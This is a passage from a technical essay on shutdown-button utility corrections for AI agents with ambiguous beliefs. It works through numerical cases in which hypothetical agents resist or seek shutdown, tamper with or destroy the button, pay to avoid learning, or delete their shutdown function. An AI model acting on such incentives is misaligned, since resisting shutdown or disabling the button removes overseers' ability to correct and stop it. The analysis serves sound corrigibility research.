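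None of this helps if every belief is false. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues suggest that people who think all their models are false can still ask which one is closest to the truth. But suppose the real machine produces 10 and also stops cleanly, with s = 6, and the designers class it as heavy because that is the closest match. They set the correction at 10, so a press is worth 10 + 6 = 16 and no press is worth 10. An agent that suspects this has a reason to seek shutdown.

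An agent that calculates its own utility can avoid the need for evidence by adding f_P to its estimate under each belief. This creates another difficulty, because the payments can change which belief is the worst. Suppose a maxmin agent can stop the machine gently or abruptly:

| Way of stopping | Shutdown utility if heavy | Shutdown utility if light |
|---|---|---|
| Gently | 0 | 6 |
| Abruptly | −5 | 6.1 |

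Without a correction, the agent stops the machine gently, because the worst case is 0, compared with −5 for an abrupt stop. Suppose the correction is 10 if the machine is heavy and −2 if it is light. A gentle stop then has a value of 10 if the machine is heavy and 4 if it is light, and an abrupt stop has values of 5 and 4.1. The worst case for both is now a light machine, so the agent stops abruptly to gain 0.1, and does 5 units of damage if the machine is heavy.

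Recomputing the correction for an abrupt stop doesn't help. The payments become 15 and −2.1, and the agent still prefers to stop abruptly, by 4 to 3.9. Unlike the standard correction, this one is circular, since s_P depends on f_P and f_P depends on s_P. Making the agent ignore its payments once somebody has pressed the button wouldn't solve the problem either, because before the press it would still value an abrupt stop more highly and would have a reason to disable that rule.

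### Managing the news under ambiguity

A belief-by-belief correction leaves the agent maximising n under every belief, so it still has a motive to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Suppose heads is worth 10 and tails 0, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. The arm raises n from between 2 and 8, depending on the belief, to 10 under every belief. A maxmin agent gains 8 from the arm, compared with 5 for an agent that is certain the coin is fair. An agent that gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.8 and has a logarithmic φ gains 6, and an optimist gains only 2.

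An agent that dislikes ambiguity values the arm more because the arm removes both the bad result and the unknown odds from the running branch. This gives the agent a motive to have itself switched off in situations that are merely unclear. Suppose it is equally likely to face a task worth 5 or a bet on the same coin. An agent that averages its beliefs puts the chance of heads at one half, so it values both tasks at 5 and gains nothing from an arm that presses the button whenever it faces the bet. A maxmin agent values its prospects at 3.5 without this arm and 5 with it, so it would give up almost 1.5 units to be shut down whenever it did not know the odds.

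## How far can small doubts about a rarely seen shutdown tilt the agent?

If people almost never press the shutdown button, an agent that is 99% sure of its model of the world may be only about 50% sure of what a press would lead to. Whether this makes it resist shutdown depends on which doubts the agent allows, and on whether it looks for one worst case for its whole plan or a separate one for each branch.

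### Robust Bayesian analysis

*An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, by the statistician James Berger, defines its subject as the study of "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The main input is the prior, the probability distribution a person holds before seeing the data. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) repeats Berger's reason for distrusting any single prior, that nobody can state one without error, especially in a limited time. A robust analysis therefore uses a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers they give.

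One widely used class starts from a best guess, P0, and allows a limited amount of error:

P = (1 − ε)P0 + εQ.

*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) calls Q a contamination, and ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible. In the widest version, Q can be any distribution. *Sequential ε-Contamination with Learning* (Kato, Nishimura and Ozaki, 2019) describes someone with such beliefs as (1 − ε) × 100% certain of the best guess and completely ignorant otherwise. The class is still used in machine learning, where *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (Caprio, 2024) applies it to the problem of moving probability from one distribution to another at the lowest cost.

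As before, the shutdown calculations below are new applications of published formulas.

### From a 1% doubt to a 50% doubt

Suppose the agent's best guess is that n = 7, as in the running example, and that people will press the button with probability q = 0.01. It expects a shutdown to be worth 0 on average, but considers any value from −10 to 10 possible. The designers set f = 7, and ε is 0.01.

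In an example with 10,000 possible futures, the agent trusts its best guess about 9,900 of them, and 99 of those contain a press. It knows nothing about the other 100. In the worst case for its knowledge of shutdown, all 100 contain a press, so it knows nothing about 100 of the 199 futures with a press, or about 50%.

In general, if an event has probability p under the best guess, the agent's doubt about what follows it can be as large as

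ε / ((1 − ε)p + ε).

Kato and colleagues prove this formula, as do Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009) in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*. As Eichberger and colleagues put it, the less likely the event was, the less confidence the person keeps in their best guess after it happens.

| Probability of a press | Largest doubt about shutdown | Range of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | −0.20 to 0.20 |
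| 0.1 | 9% | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 50% | −5.03 to 5.03 |
| 0.001 | 91% | −9.10 to 9.10 |

The running branch hardly changes, because it contains nearly all the futures. If all 100 doubtful futures lack a press, they make up only about 1% of the 9,901 futures in that branch, so n lies between 6.93 and 7.03.

The range of s also depends on the worst shutdown the agent can imagine. If that shutdown has a value of −1,000, the lowest value of s is about −503, even though the agent is 99% sure of a model in which shutdown is harmless on average.

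### Judging the plan as a whole

Suppose the agent applies the maxmin rule once, to its whole plan. The 9,900 futures it trusts are worth 7 on average whatever q is, because f = 7 is the right correction for the best guess. In the other 100, it assumes the worst outcome it can imagine, a shutdown worth −10 with a correction of 7. The plan is therefore worth

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−3) = 6.90.

The probability of a press doesn't appear in this sum, so the agent is neutral for every q strictly between 0 and 1. Doubt lowers the value of all its plans by the same amount.

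The agent can still gain a little by removing the shutdown branch. If a press is impossible, the worst outcome is a failed project worth 0, and the plan is worth 0.99 × 7 = 6.93. The agent would therefore give up to 0.03 to destroy the button, but nothing to make a press less likely. It also gains nothing by making a press certain, since the worst outcome is still −3.

This exception could be serious if the agent fears a disaster. If the worst shutdown has a value of −1,000, destroying the button is worth 9.93 to the agent, more than its project is worth. But the agent gains this only if it is sure that destroying the button would work. If it thinks the 100 doubtful futures might contain a press anyway, it gains nothing.

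An agent may also be less sure about acts it has never tried, such as tampering with the button. If ε is 0.02 for a plan that involves tampering and 0.01 for one that doesn't, tampering is worth 6.80 and not tampering is worth 6.90, so the agent leaves the button alone.

### Judging each branch separately

Now suppose the agent looks for the worst case in each branch and then combines the results. In the running branch, the worst case is n = 6.93. In the shutdown branch, it is s = −5.03, which the correction raises to 1.97. A press appears to leave the agent almost 5 units worse off, so it resists.

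The two methods give different results because the second counts the 100 doubtful futures twice. The agent gets 6.93 for the running branch by putting all 100 there and 1.97 for the shutdown branch by putting the same 100 there, but no single belief in the class does both.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe this sort of disagreement as the difference between two games against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the agent's set. In one game he picks before anyone knows whether the event has happened, and in the other he picks afterwards. If he picks first, he has only one 1% doubt to use against the agent, but if he waits to see whether the button is pressed, he can use the full 1% in either branch.

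Kato and colleagues use two coin tosses to show that the ε-contamination class is not rectangular, so combining two of its beliefs can produce one outside it. Suppose the best guess is that both coins are fair and independent, and ε = 0.2. One belief in the class gives the first coin a 40% chance of tails, and another gives the second coin a 40% chance of tails regardless of how the first lands. Combining them gives two tails a probability of 16%, but every belief in the class gives it at least 20%.

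An agent could enlarge its set until such combinations belong to it. Kato and colleagues prove that the smallest enlargement leaves the agent's beliefs within each branch exactly as they were, and that judging the whole plan then gives the same answer as judging it in stages. In the shutdown example, the agent must also allow for error in q, which could be as high as 0.0199. Its plan is then worth

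0.9801 × 6.93 + 0.0199 × 1.97 ≈ 6.83.

The effect of changing q depends on whether the agent recalculates the branch values. If it does, a more likely press also makes it less uncertain about shutdown. At q = 0.5, for example, the worst s is only −0.20. The two effects very nearly cancel, and the plan is worth 6.83 at every q strictly between 0 and 1. The agent resists more likely presses only if it keeps its original branch values.

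| How the agent judges its plan | Press impossible | q = 0.01 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 6.93 | 6.90 | 6.90 |
| By branch, with new branch values for each q | 6.93 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| By branch, with the values from q = 0.01 | 6.93 | 6.83 | 4.43 |

The agent in the last row would give up as much as 2.40 to stop the programmers from raising the chance of a press from 0.01 to 0.5. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent is unsure what shutdown does because it has hardly ever seen one, it learns nothing about shutdown from a plan to press the button more often. It is still just as unsure about each shutdown, and it now expects more of them.

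The designers could remove this agent's motive by using the worst-case correction, which is 6.93 + 5.03, or about 11.95 when computed from unrounded values. But an agent that judges its plan as a whole would then gain 2.40 by raising q from 0.01 to 0.5, so it would seek shutdown. A correction chosen for one method therefore creates an equally large problem under the other.

An agent that weights the best and worst cases equally is again close to neutral, but only because the imagined values of shutdown are symmetric. It values the shutdown branch at 7 and the running branch at 6.98.

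### Why a single correction can work here

The whole-plan agent's neutrality seems to conflict with the earlier result that no single number works for every attitude to ambiguity unless n − s is the same under every belief. In the contaminated class, n − s ranges from 1.97 to 12.03 when q is 0.01, yet f = 7 makes the whole-plan agent neutral. It would also make an optimist neutral, because the optimist's plan is worth 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 17 = 7.10 at every q between 0 and 1.

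The earlier result assumes that the agent can change q while n and s stay the same under each belief. In the contaminated class, however, the agent's acts change q only in the 9,900 futures that follow the best guess and have no effect on the 100 doubtful ones. When q rises, there are more harmless shutdowns alongside the 100 disastrous ones, so the average value of a shutdown rises by just enough to keep the plan's value constant. Under each belief in the class, the agent is therefore neutral about its acts, even though the two branches may have very different values.

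The first assumption fits someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that their whole picture of the world is wrong. The second fits someone who doesn't know what happens when a particular machine is switched off, because that ignorance applies to every extra press. An agent that has rarely been shut down is likely to have at least some of the second kind of doubt, so designers cannot rely on whole-plan neutrality.

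### Reporting the range

Designers can report how much the residual incentive varies across a class of beliefs, as robust Bayesian statisticians do for other quantities. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the incentive is 0 under the best guess and lies between −5.03 and 5.03 across the class. Without a correction, it would lie between −12.03 and −1.97. The correction removes the average incentive to resist but leaves the range just as wide.

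The designers should also say whether the two branches' worst cases can come from different beliefs. Allowing this would widen the range slightly, to between −5.06 and 5.10. The range alone doesn't show what the agent will do, so a report also needs to state how the agent judges its plans and how much it would gain by making a press impossible.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* calls this kind of range a global measure and contrasts it with local measures, which use derivatives to show how quickly an answer changes as the error grows from zero. Here the lowest s initially falls by 1,000 units per unit of ε, so an error of one in 10,000 is enough to create an incentive of about 0.1.

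If the range is wide, *Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Rios Insua and Ruggeri, 2000) recommends narrowing the class with further constraints or collecting more data. For a shutdown button, the obvious way to get data is to hold drills. If drills raised q to 0.2, the range would shrink to between −0.48 and 0.48 even if ε stayed at 0.01, and it would shrink further if the drills also showed that shutdown was harmless. But the agent that keeps its old branch values would give up as much as 0.93 to prevent the drills, so it would be safer to hold them before the agent can interfere.

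### Choosing the class

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists four criteria that Berger proposed for a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and possible to extend to problems with more dimensions. These criteria often conflict. A class with only a few adjustable parameters is simple but may leave out the errors that matter. A class that fixes the probabilities of a few events is natural to elicit but allows some implausible distributions. For example, if designers specified only that the chance of a press is 1%, s could be anywhere from −10 to 10.

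The ε-contamination class is fairly easy to compute with, and analysts can make it smaller by restricting Q. Berger and Berliner study versions that require Q to be symmetric with a single peak, or the resulting distribution to have a single peak. The table applies similar restrictions to shutdown, assuming that shutdown is worth exactly 0 under the best guess.

| Contaminations allowed | Range of s at q = 0.01 | Worst value of shutdown with f = 7 |
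|---|---|---|
| Any | −5.03 to 5.03 | 1.97 |
| Those with a single peak at 0 | −2.51 to 2.51 | 4.49 |
| Those that keep the chance of a press at 1% | −0.10 to 0.10 | 6.90 |
| Those symmetric around 0 | 0 | 7 |

The symmetric class looks reassuring only because it assumes that shutdown is as likely to go unexpectedly well as unexpectedly badly, and designers would need evidence for that. The third class removes the magnification while still allowing any mistake about what shutdown does. Both ways of judging the plan then give it a value of 6.93 − 0.03q, so the agent has only a slight motive to resist.

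Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, show why making a class smaller may not be enough. They study dilation, in which a person's range of probabilities for an event widens whatever they observe. If two events are independent under the best guess and the best guess rules nothing out, an ε-contamination class dilates for any ε above zero. They conclude that the shape of the class matters, not its size. They prove that, among the usual neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution, only density-ratio classes avoid dilation. These classes limit how far the relative odds of any two outcomes can differ from those under the best guess.

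A density-ratio class can reverse the agent's incentive. Suppose the best guess is that a shutdown has a 1% chance of being worth −10, a 1% chance of being worth 10, and is otherwise worth 0. If all relative odds can be wrong by up to 5%, n lies between 6.90 and 7.10, but s differs from 0 by at most 0.005, however rare a press is. With f = 7, a maxmin agent values a guaranteed press about 0.10 more than no press, so it leans towards shutdown. The agent with the contaminated class had about as much doubt about its project, but it resisted shutdown.

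Pericchi notes that density-ratio classes have many advantages, but that their bounds can be very difficult to assess. Because these classes are defined by relative odds around a best guess, any outcome with zero probability under that guess has zero probability throughout the class. An agent whose best guess omits a dangerous kind of shutdown would therefore be unconcerned about it only because it treats that shutdown as impossible.

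Pericchi also distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone might hold, from a reasonable class of priors, in which only the overall bounds need to make sense. The second kind can include absurd beliefs. When designers use the class to check a correction, an absurd belief only makes the reported range too wide. But a maxmin agent given the same class may act on that belief, because it always plans for the worst belief in the class.

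Requiring all the beliefs to agree on the chance of a press, as in the third row of the table, also has a drawback. If every belief gives a press the same 1% chance, the agent can't learn from a press which belief is right. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, find that a strong constraint on the probability of the data makes an analysis robust but makes learning impossible. As analysts relax the constraint, learning becomes possible, but tiny changes to the prior can drastically alter the conclusions.

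## Does neutrality last as the agent learns?

A correction that balances the running and shutdown branches may stop balancing them as the agent learns, because n and s change. An agent with a single probability distribution can stay neutral by recomputing its correction, but this brings back one of the method's old defects. Some news will make an agent with a belief set want to be shut down, whatever the news turns out to be. The shutdown figures below are new calculations that apply general rules about learning to the correction term.

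### A fixed correction goes out of date

In the running example, the project has a 0.7 chance of yielding 10, so n = 7, s = 0 and f = 7. Suppose the agent first carries out a trial run, which has a 60% chance of going well. A good trial raises the project's chance of success to 0.9, and a bad one lowers it to 0.4. These average out at the original estimate:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7.

If f stays at 7, the agent stops being neutral whether the trial goes well or badly. After a good trial, n is 9 and the agent would give up to 2 to prevent a button press. After a bad trial, n is 4 and it would give up to 3 to cause one. Soares and colleagues illustrate this kind of drift with their example of a balanced agent that wins the lottery.

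Before the trial, the two incentives cancel out, so the agent is neutral about any press that has nothing to do with the result. But it already has a motive to take control of its button. If it could prevent a press after a good trial and cause one after a bad trial, its prospects would be worth

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2.

It would therefore give up to 1.2 now for control of the button later. The more an agent expects to learn, the more this control is worth to it.

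### Recomputing the correction

The obvious remedy is to update f whenever the agent learns something. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history (each possible sequence of actions and observations so far). With one yes-or-no observation a day, there are more than a million possible sequences by the twentieth day, so the agent would have to calculate its correction as it went along.

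Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a dilemma for such an agent and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. If the agent judges the future by today's correction, it will disapprove of its later self. Today's agent values a press at 7, so it wants its later self to press the button after a bad trial, when the project is worth only 4. The later self will have set f = 4 and will see no reason to press it. If the later self will be able to press the button, today's agent would give up as much as 1.2 to stop it from updating the correction.

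The agent could instead account for the corrections its later selves will use, which are 9 after a good trial and 4 after a bad one. Their expected value is 7, so the agent is neutral both now and later. But it no longer cares about its shutdown utility, and the defect that led it to write unsafe construction software now extends to its own code. It would delete its shutdown function to save 0.01 units, because later corrections would make up for any damage this caused after a button press.

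The agent's neutrality over time also depends on its estimate today being the average of the estimates it might have tomorrow. This always holds if the agent updates a single distribution by Bayes' rule, but it isn't guaranteed if the agent has a belief set.

### News that lowers the worst case either way

The usual way to update a belief set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution, dropping any that assigned the evidence zero probability. This often narrows the set, but it can also cause the dilation that Wasserman and Seidenfeld studied, where a range of probabilities widens no matter what the agent learns.

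Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so n = 5, s = 0 and f = 5. A second, independent coin lands heads with probability b, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent sees neither coin but learns whether they match.

The coins match if both land heads or both land tails. The chance of this is

½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½,

whatever b is, so the answer tells the agent nothing about b. But if the coins match, the first coin landed heads exactly when the second did, so its chance of heads is now b. If they don't match, its chance of heads is 1 − b. Either way, the agent has gone from a known chance of one half to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and n could be anything from 1 to 9.

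An agent that uses the maxmin rule now values its prospects at 1 + 4q. It would give up as much as 4 to be shut down, whichever answer it received. An optimist would value its prospects at 9 − 4q and resist shutdown just as strongly. The effect is smaller when the agent is less uncertain about the second coin. If b lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the maxmin agent would give up only 1.

Further evidence may reverse the dilation. If the agent has learned that the coins match and then sees that the second landed heads, it knows that the first did too. But more data does not always help. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, found that dilation also occurs asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models.

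Recomputing the correction from the worst case does not help much either. After the news, the lowest n is 1, so f falls from 5 to 1 and the agent is neutral again. But before the news, the agent can see that a later press will bring it only 1, while the fair coin is still worth 5, so it has a motive to prevent any press after the news. The table shows the value of the agent's prospects under three corrections, where q is the chance of a press after the news, assuming the press doesn't depend on the answer.

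| Correction | Value before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 1 + 4q |
| Recomputed from the worst case | 5 − 4q | 1 |
| Recomputed separately for each belief | 5 | 1 |

The last row uses the belief-by-belief correction, which is 10b after a match and 10(1 − b) after a mismatch. These average 5 for every b, so the agent is neutral about a press at both times. Bayes' rule keeps each belief's estimates consistent over time, even though the lowest estimate in the set changes sharply. The designers still have to find out which belief is true, and the agent still values its project at 5 before the news and 1 after it.

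### Paying not to learn

An agent that can foresee dilation has a reason to avoid learning the answer. Suppose f stays at 5 and causing a press uses up 3 units. After either answer, the agent will cause the press, because running has a worst case of 1 and shutdown gives a sure 2. Before the answer, it values both running and an ordinary press at 5. It expects learning the answer to leave it with 2, so it would give up as much as 3 units to stay ignorant.

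This could never happen to an agent with precise beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers such an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent with the trial run could swap its project for a sure 6. Without the trial, it keeps the project, for an expected utility of 7. With the trial, it keeps the project after a good result and swaps it after a bad one, which raises its expected utility to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8.

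*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that Good's result does not hold for belief sets. In its example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A coin toss picks an urn, and a bet wins 3 if the marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. But anyone who learns which urn the coin picked knows nothing about the chance of black, and in the worst case the bet now loses 1. A maxmin agent would then refuse the bet and get nothing, so it would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

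Bradley and Steele explain the trouble by treating each belief in the set as a member of a committee. In the coin example, a member who is sure that b = 0.9 would run the project after a match, when it is worth 9, and choose shutdown for a sure 2 after a mismatch. This member values the news at ½ × 9 + ½ × 2 = 5.5, which is more than 5. A member who is sure that b = 0.1 would do the reverse and expect the same gain. Each would welcome the news if they were in charge, but both know that the committee will choose shutdown after either answer and get 2, so both vote against learning.

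The agent could also hear the news and disregard it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a belief set is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant. If the agent ignores whether the coins match, it still values its project at 5 and stays neutral. But the answer might be useful later. If the agent remembers whether the coins matched, seeing the second coin will let it know for certain what its project is worth. If it has discarded the answer, it will learn nothing about the project's value from that coin.

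### Enlarging the belief set

The agent with the two coins lacks what economists call dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent prefers one plan to another now if it will prefer that plan whatever it learns next. This agent will prefer a sure 2 to its project after either answer, but it prefers the project beforehand.

Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent that uses the maxmin rule at every stage has this property exactly when its belief set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. For the two coins, a rectangular set must let the first coin's chance of heads after a match vary independently of its chance after a mismatch. In the original beliefs, one chance is b and the other is 1 − b, so each determines the other. The smallest rectangular set that contains those beliefs also allows both chances to be 0.1.

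With the enlarged set, the agent values its project at 1 both before and after the news, so it no longer has any reason to avoid the news. If designers use the worst-case correction, f = 1, the agent is neutral throughout. But the set now includes a belief that gives a fair coin a 10% chance of landing heads, so the agent would swap a project worth 5 for a sure 2 before learning anything. If the designers leave f at 5, the agent seeks shutdown from the start.

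Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend this enlargement with a similar example. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has even odds. The person will first learn whether the ball drawn is red or blue, or instead yellow or pink. After either answer, the chance of winning could be anything from zero to one. In the enlarged set, the chance has that full range even before the person learns anything. They regard the original set as the objective evidence and the enlarged set as the beliefs of a cautious person who also wants to be consistent. They point out that the extra beliefs are not arbitrary, since a set that is already rectangular gains none.

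The enlargement depends on what the agent expects to learn, and when. Suppose that instead of learning whether the coins match, the agent will see how the second coin landed. This tells it nothing about the first coin, the original set is already rectangular, and the same project is worth 5 instead of 1. Epstein and Schneider fix the order of information in advance, which suits an investor waiting for scheduled announcements. It suits an agent less well if its actions determine what it observes or its programmers can install a new sensor.

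A comparable restriction applies to the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent averages over its beliefs. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a condition, similar to rectangularity, that determines when such an agent can be dynamically consistent.

### Living with inconsistency

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion leads people to avoid information and to care about irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. In their view, this counts against treating the choices in Ellsberg's experiments as rational at all. A designer who agreed would give the agent a single distribution, which avoids dilation but risks getting that distribution wrong.

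Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the behaviour comes from a trade-off that people can reasonably make. A theory can have any two of three features: every possible attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means that only what can still happen affects a choice. Epstein and Schneider keep the last two by restricting the range of attitudes. Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency and assume that people foresee their own changes of mind. Such people still value information, but they also value being able to commit to a plan, and may refuse information that would undermine a commitment. Siniscalchi adds that if people have thought about their preferences and aren't ashamed of them, a theorist who objects is only expressing another preference.

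This is a good defence of a person's right to be inconsistent, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent with the two coins could bind its later self to leave the button alone, the news would do it no harm, and it would give up as much as 3 to bind itself this way. Bradley and Steele use the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will make him want to jump overboard. The agent might lock the button so that only the programmers can press it, which they would welcome, but it could also destroy the button. With f = 5, it is neutral about presses before it hears the news, so it will choose whichever method uses up less.

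### Keeping track of what did not happen

The remaining option is to give up consequentialism. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with belief sets that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment, does this with a different update rule, equivalent to one Gilboa and Schmeidler described in 1993. When news rules out some futures, the agent records, for each belief, how probable the news was and how much utility it had expected from the excluded futures. It then finds the lowest total expected utility across its beliefs, counting both the remaining and the excluded futures.

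Suppose the agent had planned to run its project after either answer, with no press, and it learns that the coins match. Under a belief b, it had expected ½ × 10(1 − b) = 5 − 5b from a mismatch. Running the project now adds ½ × 10b = 5b. The total is 5 for every b, so the agent still values running at 5, as it did before learning this. It doesn't seek shutdown and has no reason to avoid the answer.

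The agent is still not neutral. With f = 5, a press after the match adds ½ × 5 = 2.5, for a total of 7.5 − 5b, which is only 3 in the worst case, when b is 0.9. The agent would therefore give up as much as 4 to prevent the press, because the news had only a one-half chance and the agent counts losses after it at half their size. An agent that updated each belief by Bayes' rule would give up the same amount to cause the press.

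More generally, let q be the chance of a press after a match and r the chance of a press after a mismatch. The agent's prospects are worth

5 − 2 × |q − r|,

or 5 minus twice the gap between the two chances. The agent is neutral about changes that affect q and r equally, but it wants the chance of a press to be the same as it would have been after the other answer. This is because running the project after both answers cancels out the uncertainty about b, as does shutting down after both. If programmers decide to press the button only when the coins match, the agent will resist.

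The belief-by-belief correction removes this motive too. With it, a press after a match gives the agent 10b, which is what the project was worth under the same belief, and the total is 5 for any q and r. In this example, combining the correction with the infra-Bayesian update makes the agent neutral and consistent without adding any beliefs to its set.

This combination requires the agent to remember what it would have done, and what it expected to gain, in situations that never arose. And if the agent later finds a mistake in its earlier reasoning, it has good reason to abandon the old plan, along with the values it recorded for excluded futures.

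### When every model is wrong

All these update rules rely on the agent starting with reasonable beliefs. If none of its models is correct, learning may only make it more confident in a false one. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian's probability concentrates on the models closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy.

Suppose an agent carries out a long series of similar projects, each yielding 10 if it succeeds. The agent thinks the chance of success is either 0.4 or 0.7 and at first finds these equally likely, so n = 5.5. The real chance is 0.5. The designers know this and set f = 5, so the agent begins with a slight motive to resist shutdown. After 100 projects, half of them successful, the agent favours 0.4, the value closer to the truth, by about 800 to one. Now n is about 4, so the agent seeks shutdown, and further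 projects will only make it more confident in 0.4.

The agent's beliefs may also never settle. Suppose its two models give success chances of 0.25 and 0.75, equally far from the true chance of 0.5. Each success triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each failure divides them by three. When successes are four ahead, the agent favours 0.75 by 81 to one and n is about 7.4. When failures are four ahead, n is about 2.6. Both leads will recur as long as the projects continue, so with f = 5 the agent will alternate between resisting shutdown and seeking it. A correction that the agent recomputes from its own beliefs would keep it neutral, but the correction would swing between about 2.6 and 7.4 while the real value of a project stayed at 5.

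### What the agent never finds out about shutdown

In Berk's setting, the agent's actions don't affect the data it receives. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended the idea in 2016 to agents whose choices affect what they observe. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it favours the models that best fit the evidence its actions produce. A mistaken belief can therefore last indefinitely if it leads the agent to avoid the evidence against it.

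An agent that prevents shutdown may never correct its mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose n = 7 and shutdown is harmless, so s = 0, but the agent thinks s is equally likely to be 0 or −20. Its estimate of s is then −10. If the designers set f = 7, the agent's prospects are worth 7 − 10q, so it prevents presses whenever it can. Without a press, it sees no evidence that could distinguish the two theories, so it still finds them equally likely after a million days, even though one of them is correct.

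One-sided learning can also destroy neutrality that an agent had at the start. In an earlier example, n ranged from 4 to 10, s ranged from −3 to 3 and f was 7. A maxmin agent was neutral because both branches were worth 4 in the worst case. Suppose that years of work teach this agent that n is exactly 7, but nobody ever presses the button. Its prospects are now worth

(1 − q) × 7 + q × (−3 + 7) = 7 − 3q,

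and it resists shutdown. Nothing has happened to make shutdown look worse. The agent has simply become sure of the value of running, while its doubts about shutdown are as wide as ever.

An agent with the standard correction will not look for the missing evidence. It acts as if nobody will press the button, so information about what follows a press is worth nothing to it. It would not give up even 0.01 units to find out whether its shutdown procedure works. An agent that nobody switches on again can't learn from its own shutdown, so designers would have to run the tests themselves and restart the agent afterwards, or give it records of how other systems shut down.

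## What if the agent leaves options unranked when its beliefs do not settle them?

An agent that ranks two options only when all its beliefs agree on the ranking will often have no preference about its shutdown button. It could then resist shutdown or allow it, depending on how it picks among unranked options. Thornley proposes an agent that lacks some preferences because of its goals, not its beliefs, and this agent handles most kinds of ambiguity better. The figures for the correction term, and those that apply Thornley's conditions to belief sets, are new calculations from published definitions.

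### The unanimity rule

The maxmin rule ranks every pair of options, however little the agent knows. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley suggested a rule under which the agent prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected utility under every belief in its set. If A has the higher expected utility under some beliefs and B under others, the agent leaves the pair unranked. An agent that leaves some pairs unranked has incomplete preferences.

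Suppose again that n lies between 4 and 10, s = 0 and f = 7, and that the agent can spend 1 unit up front to cut the chance of a press by 0.8. Its expected utility then changes by

0.8 × (n − 7) − 1,

which is −3.4 if n is 4 and +1.4 if n is 10. The beliefs disagree, so the agent doesn't rank resisting against leaving the button alone. If resisting costs more than 2.4, it lowers expected utility under every belief, and the agent prefers to leave the button alone. With the same beliefs and the same correction, a maxmin agent would seek shutdown and an optimist would resist it.

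An agent that has no ranking between two options responds differently to a small bonus than an agent that is indifferent between them. Suppose resisting carries no penalty. An agent that is certain n = 7 is indifferent, so a bonus of 0.01 for resisting is enough to make it resist. For the agent with the belief set, the same bonus only shifts the range from [−2.4, 2.4] to [−2.39, 2.41], and the agent will have no preference until the bonus exceeds 2.4.

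A gap of this kind appeals to designers because the two branches can be out of balance by a fair amount before the agent is required to do anything about its button. Thornley's theorems, and those of Soares and colleagues, assume complete preferences, under which an agent is neutral only if the branches are exactly balanced. But the same gap that lets the agent leave the button alone when tampering would bring a bonus of 2 also lets it tamper when tampering carries a penalty of 2.

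### Choosing among unranked options

The unanimity rule needs a second rule for what the agent may do when it has no preference. Maximality permits any option unless the agent prefers another available option. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s, is stricter and permits an option only if it is the best available under at least one belief in the set. Bewley himself suggested inertia, under which the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

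With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility usually permit the same choices. With three, they can permit different ones. Suppose the button has a 0.5 chance of being pressed, and the agent can leave that chance alone, cut it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Either kind of tampering also saves 0.1 units of electricity. The table shows how much the agent gains compared with leaving the button alone.

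| Option | If n = 4 | If n = 7 | If n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a press less likely | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Make a press more likely | 1.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Maximality permits all three options, because neither kind of tampering is better than leaving the button alone under every belief. E-admissibility forbids leaving the button alone, because one kind of tampering or the other is better whatever n is. An agent that follows E-admissibility must therefore tamper, although the rule doesn't determine in which direction. An agent with inertia leaves the button alone.

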